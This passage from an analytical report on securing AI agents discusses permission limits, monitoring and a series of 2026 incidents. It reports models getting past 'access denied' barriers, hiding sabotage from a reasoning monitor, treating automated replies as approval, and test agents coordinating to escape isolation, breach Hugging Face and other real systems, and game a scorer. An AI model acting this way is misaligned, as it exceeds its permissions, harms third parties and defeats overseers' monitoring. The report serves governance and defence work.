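If the assistant's credentials can't release a payment, the attack success rate for that action is zero, provided the payment system works and the assistant can't obtain other credentials. Neither training nor a classifier can guarantee that rate, because both depend on a model judging text correctly.

Forbidding a step also blocks legitimate jobs that need it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) measured this loss with a system called CaMeL. Like the firm's two-part assistant, CaMeL gives no tools to the model that reads untrusted text. Another model, which sees only the user's request, writes a plan as a short program. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and refuses any action that breaks a policy. On AgentDojo, the kit that CAISI used, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks and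 an unprotected system completed 84%. The protection therefore lost roughly one in twelve of the tasks that the unprotected system could do. CaMeL's guarantee covers what planted text can make the agent do, but not whether the data is true.

Some approval rules look like outside limits but depend on the model to follow them. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI tested it on deliberately confusing workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

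| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a lot and Astra less. At Astra's rate of 4.3%, a firm that gave it 50 equally confusing payment jobs could expect about two unauthorised transactions. An approval gate in the payment system would hold those two for the manager to review, but the manager might not notice the problem.

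An outside limit also has to cover every route to the forbidden action. In another of OpenAI's tests, the models met a barrier mid-task, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off controls that might have stopped the models, but even a 19% rate is a good reason to keep the assistant out of the supplier records as well.

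The limits are software, which the newest models are good at breaking. In December 2026 AISI published a test on Zero Energy, a hardened imitation of a company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

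AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a version from before the release and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Even so, a restriction on an assistant holds only if the assistant can't break into the system that enforces it, so that system needs patches like any other.

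Permission limits also don't stop the employee who asks for fake invoices. Only a safeguard that reads the request might stop him, and it will sometimes be wrong. The firm therefore needs both kinds of safeguard. It makes sense to put permission limits on the few actions where the firm could not tolerate a mistake, such as a large payment to a new account, and to accept some errors on the rest.

### Monitoring

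Monitoring lets an agent act while checking for signs of trouble. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm may occur first, because the monitor runs while the model works. For some software connections, it can raise an alert but can't pause anything. OpenAI also says the monitoring takes significant computing power.

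To test its monitors, OpenAI gave Astra a coding job and a sabotage task, and told it to hide the sabotage. Astra was considerably better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the models' reasoning. A monitor that also had access to their actions, and that OpenAI had adapted to this test, caught nearly every case. But OpenAI had set that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The production system has to select the alarms that are urgent enough to alert the security team, and it sometimes gave real sabotage too low a priority.

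The loss of visible reasoning also affects other results. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor counted serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The monitor relied largely on the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like, doing so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol with reasoning of similar length. Some of the drop from 73 to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real, but this count can't show how much.

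### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a simulation testing whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra breaks rules when a task is difficult. Astra and other models were given hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

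AISI had switched off the classifiers that are meant to block such activity. Evaluators do this to measure a model's underlying ability, as OpenAI explains in its account of another AISI test. The 29.2% therefore isn't a failure rate for the product customers use. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop this behaviour, but that isn't a test result. Measuring how well they work would require repeating the simulation with the classifiers on and comparing the two rates.

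In the simulation, one clearer passage of written instructions cut the rate of the behaviour thirtyfold with almost no loss of useful work, but didn't eliminate it. According to a separate pair of AISI figures in OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% probably come from different versions of the test, so the 0.4% shouldn't be compared with the 29.2%.

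Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The firm would have the same problem if the assistant treated a manager's out-of-office message as consent. A payment system that requires a named approver wouldn't accept the message as approval, however the assistant interpreted it.

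Astra's behavior outside a simulation is less clear. It often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified its environment as simulated. However, in earlier incidents, other developers' models mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation and then acted outside their permitted limits. AISI concludes that Astra could possibly attempt such an attack in a real environment.

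OpenAI had run a similar test, also without production safeguards. It gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra therefore looked far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and far more dangerous in AISI's, although both tests measured whether a model would attack an off-limits target when its assigned task was too hard. The firm would learn more from planting fifty false invoices in its own assistant's inbox than from either ranking.

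## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the classifications and controls?

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. This accidentally gave the companies some evidence of what models will do to real systems, which simulations can't settle. Attackers also targeted OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework whose marketplace held hundreds of malicious plugins. These incidents are a rough test of the governance frameworks, since each one should fit a category and have at least one control that could have stopped it.

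### What happened

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment meant to cut each agent off from the internet and the other agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

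There were warnings for weeks before agents took data from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says that agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software service in May, and that an internal team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June an alarm led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and by 13 July they had taken credentials and four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

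METR's figures are estimates. OpenAI set the dates that the three investigators could cover and could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The security company Irregular had built the test environment. The instructions to the models wrongly stated that they had no internet access.

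Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model broke into another company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

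In the Australian incident, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test in June when a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

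OpenClaw is the only one of the four cases with outside attackers. MITRE mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which adversaries rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). A defender with little time could start with these techniques.

The classifications in this table are the author's own unless a source is cited. The control numbers come from comparing the events with the wording of SP 800-53.

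| Incident | Category | Control absent | Control misconfigured | Control insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Rogue agents (ASI10); insecure communication between agents (ASI07); reward hacking, according to OpenAI | Cyber filters, switched off for the test; separate credentials for each agent (AC-06) | None known | Isolation from the internet (SC-07); incident handling (IR-04) |
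| Anthropic's tests | Rogue agents (ASI10); operational failure, then misalignment, according to Anthropic | Cyber filters, switched off for the test; monitoring that could intervene during a run (SI-04) | Isolation from the internet (SC-07) | Oversight of an outside provider (SA-09) |
| Medicare portal | Rogue agents (ASI10) | The usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models | None known | The portal's access restrictions (AC-03) |
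| OpenClaw | ATLAS attack techniques, according to Sundar; agentic supply chain compromise | Depends on each user's installation | Depends on each user's installation | Screening of plugins (SR-03), if there was any |

Isolation failed in both companies' tests, but for different reasons. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so a careful check of the settings wouldn't have been enough. In Anthropic's case, the connection was open, and one check before the run could have found it.

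### Did controls for deployment cover testing?

In the 2026 incidents, the safeguards mostly weren't running where the agents were. Both companies had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, as evaluators usually do in capability tests. OpenAI's agents also lacked the instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that its coding product has. The safeguards may well work, since in preliminary experiments, restoring the product's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack off-limits infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level.

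Anthropic made a similar claim about its own safeguards. Casar (2026), a US congressman, objected in a letter to the company that no outsider could evaluate the claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic later reported that the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. These results come from the company's own tests, though it had no obvious reason to invent the monitor's failure.

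The company frameworks help explain why the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a safeguard required only before release would not have applied to it.

The same thing happened outside cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced blocking filters for deployed models in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' chats until April 2026.

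The firm with the e-mail assistant could easily make this mistake. Suppose it tests a new version with the approval gate off because no manager wants to approve 500 fake payments. The test copy still has the real bank credentials. The written control requires a person to authorise any payment to a new account, with no exception for tests, but the engineers built the gate only into the live system.

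A life-cycle label can also make such an event sound safer than it is. In the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, the attack on Hugging Face counts as pre-deployment, which is correct for the model, but Hugging Face's computers were in everyday use.

### Did the categories fit agents that acted together?

Several categories fit part of the July attack. OWASP's "rogue agents" category describes what each agent did, and its entry on insecure communication describes the channel they used. The MIT repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks. NIST's taxonomy of attacks doesn't fit well, because it covers attacks on AI systems, and in this case the AI systems were the attackers.

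The definition of an "SI control incident" from NIST, NSA and CISA fits the agents' behaviour best, because they took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and compromised limits that OpenAI had set. The agencies published the definition in October, so the responders in July didn't have it. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

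None of these categories covers how the agents divided the work. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Some risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the rest. As a result, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. A failure analysis that examined one agent at a time would probably underestimate the danger.

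Permission checks had the same limitation. The agents could leave messages using only the access they needed to install software, so a check on any single agent would have found nothing wrong. STPA requires a diagram of who controls what and through which channels, which would have given an analyst a better chance of noticing that the "isolated" agents all shared a service. Separate credentials, which NIST's draft outline suggests under least privilege, would at least have made it easier to trace which agents were writing the messages.

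Broken exercises also played a part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Allowing for the size of each group, an unsolved exercise came up about 47 times as often as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Removing the unsolved exercises might therefore have prevented much of the cheating, but not necessarily all of it. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and they work for a long time on any hard exercise.

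OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked the company partly to get around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built one.

Commentators have also classified the failure in different ways. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes incident response in its title. These readings are compatible but suggest different fixes. Better training might have made the agents less willing to attack, and better isolation might have stopped them, but neither would have changed the decision on 27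 June to let the test continue.

### An operational failure that became misalignment

Anthropic's incidents each involved a single agent but were no easier to classify. In July the company considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told there was no internet and usually wrote that their environment was simulated.

Anthropic revised its view after further experiments. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it shouldn't have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

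A firm that records an incident only as an operational failure will add a check to its setup procedure and may never examine the model. A firm that records it only as misalignment may retrain the model and leave the connection open. The register should include both entries, because either repair might have prevented the harm and neither is certain to work next time.

The agencies' definition is harder to apply here than to the Hugging Face attack. The models had instructions to hack something, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. The statement "You have no internet access" described the environment but didn't forbid using the internet, so there may have been no limit for the models to compromise. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, which should make another incident less likely, and easier to classify if it happens.

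### Who is responsible when an outside firm runs the test?

Anthropic wrote the statement that there was no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open. It is handling the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to get things fixed but doesn't settle who should have checked for a connection. Casar asked whether anybody had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

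The frameworks only partly cover outside testers. CSA's AI Controls Matrix assigns its controls to five roles, and none of them is an outside tester. SP 800-53 goes further in SA-09, which requires an organisation to define who oversees an outside provider and to monitor whether the provider meets its requirements. If Anthropic had applied that control strictly, someone would have been responsible for confirming that the environment was sealed.

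Suppose the firm hires a contractor to test its e-mail assistant. The contractor assumes the firm has supplied a dummy bank account, and the firm assumes the contractor will disconnect the payment system. Both assumptions are reasonable, but because neither is true, the first test payment transfers real money. One line in the contract saying who must check the connection, and when, would be enough to prevent this.

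The problem may become more common, because the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord both call for more outside evaluation, and each new evaluator may need a powerful model with some safeguards turned off. A sealed environment doesn't suit every test, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. That incident raises the question of who should have been monitoring the run and able to stop it.

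### Which incidents become public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Most of the other victims noticed nothing. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected Anthropic's models. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's e-mail.

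Even then, word of the incident spread slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from government documents. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September it e-mailed a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the message the next day and later rated the incident "low" in impact. Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until 19 September, because the agency had been treating it as a cyber incident. That classification was reasonable given the damage, but it delayed telling the people whose job was to understand why an AI agent had caused it.

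Known incidents are a poor sample because they come largely from two companies that searched their records and published what they found. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, so even its well-known cases are a small selection. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* says that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

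A search can also miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did with the January incident. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, found all four known incidents and turned up no others as severe. This result is only partly reassuring, because a search that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

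Counting entries in an incident database introduces a different error, because the same incident can have more than one entry. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports and summarises them with AI, has one entry for the Anthropic breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). A month later the OECD added another, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which covers the same breaches and the company's response.

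Successful prevention leaves much less evidence than failure does. If the e-mail assistant tries to edit a supplier record and the payment system blocks the change, the only trace may be one line in a log that nobody reads. OpenAI's report mentions that its agents also made unsuccessful attempts, but it gives no total, so nobody can calculate how often isolation worked. Huwyler's claim that one taxonomy covered all 133 incidents in a sample has the same limitation, because the sample includes only reported events.

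More independent investigations would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to determine which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

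### What the companies changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every job in which a model has tools. The most serious alarms alert staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

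The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of these changes. OpenAI says its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But an internal team had seen agents using the message board about six weeks before the breach, and responders later had two alarms. An earlier warning helps only if someone has the authority and the obligation to act on it. OpenAI is also writing down who may stop a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

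Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now detects incidents faster. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The Medicare notice came almost twelve weeks after the breach. But the new hack still happened, and the September incident that led OpenAI to pause more of its training came after the company had announced its repairs.

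Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
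- let the model try to break out first, under close supervision and without internet access
- confirm that each exercise has a solution
- state which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds

The third practice would have helped OpenAI too. Anthropic also reports some improvement in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on a real network is uncertain.

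### Changes to standards and laws

The taxonomies changed fastest. MITRE reported new techniques within weeks of OpenClaw's appearance, and Microsoft cited OpenClaw as one reason for revising its taxonomy in June. But all seven of Microsoft's new categories involve an adversary, and the revision came a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

As of early December 2026, no legislature seems to have amended a law in response to the incidents. The catastrophic-risk laws in California and New York were unlikely to help much, since nobody has reported harm from any of these incidents on the scale their definition requires. The agencies' October guidance on incidents covers training and testing, but it is new guidance rather than an amended standard.

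Australia has gone furthest. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but kept the findings private. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI system. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Medicare breach broke no current law, but the police said they hadn't investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has therefore tested whether existing law would cover the breach.

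Australia's national AI standards are due by the end of the year, and legislation is due in 2027. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), tells the government to "consider" requiring that misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents be reported within a time limit. That wording is softer than some of the headlines. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.
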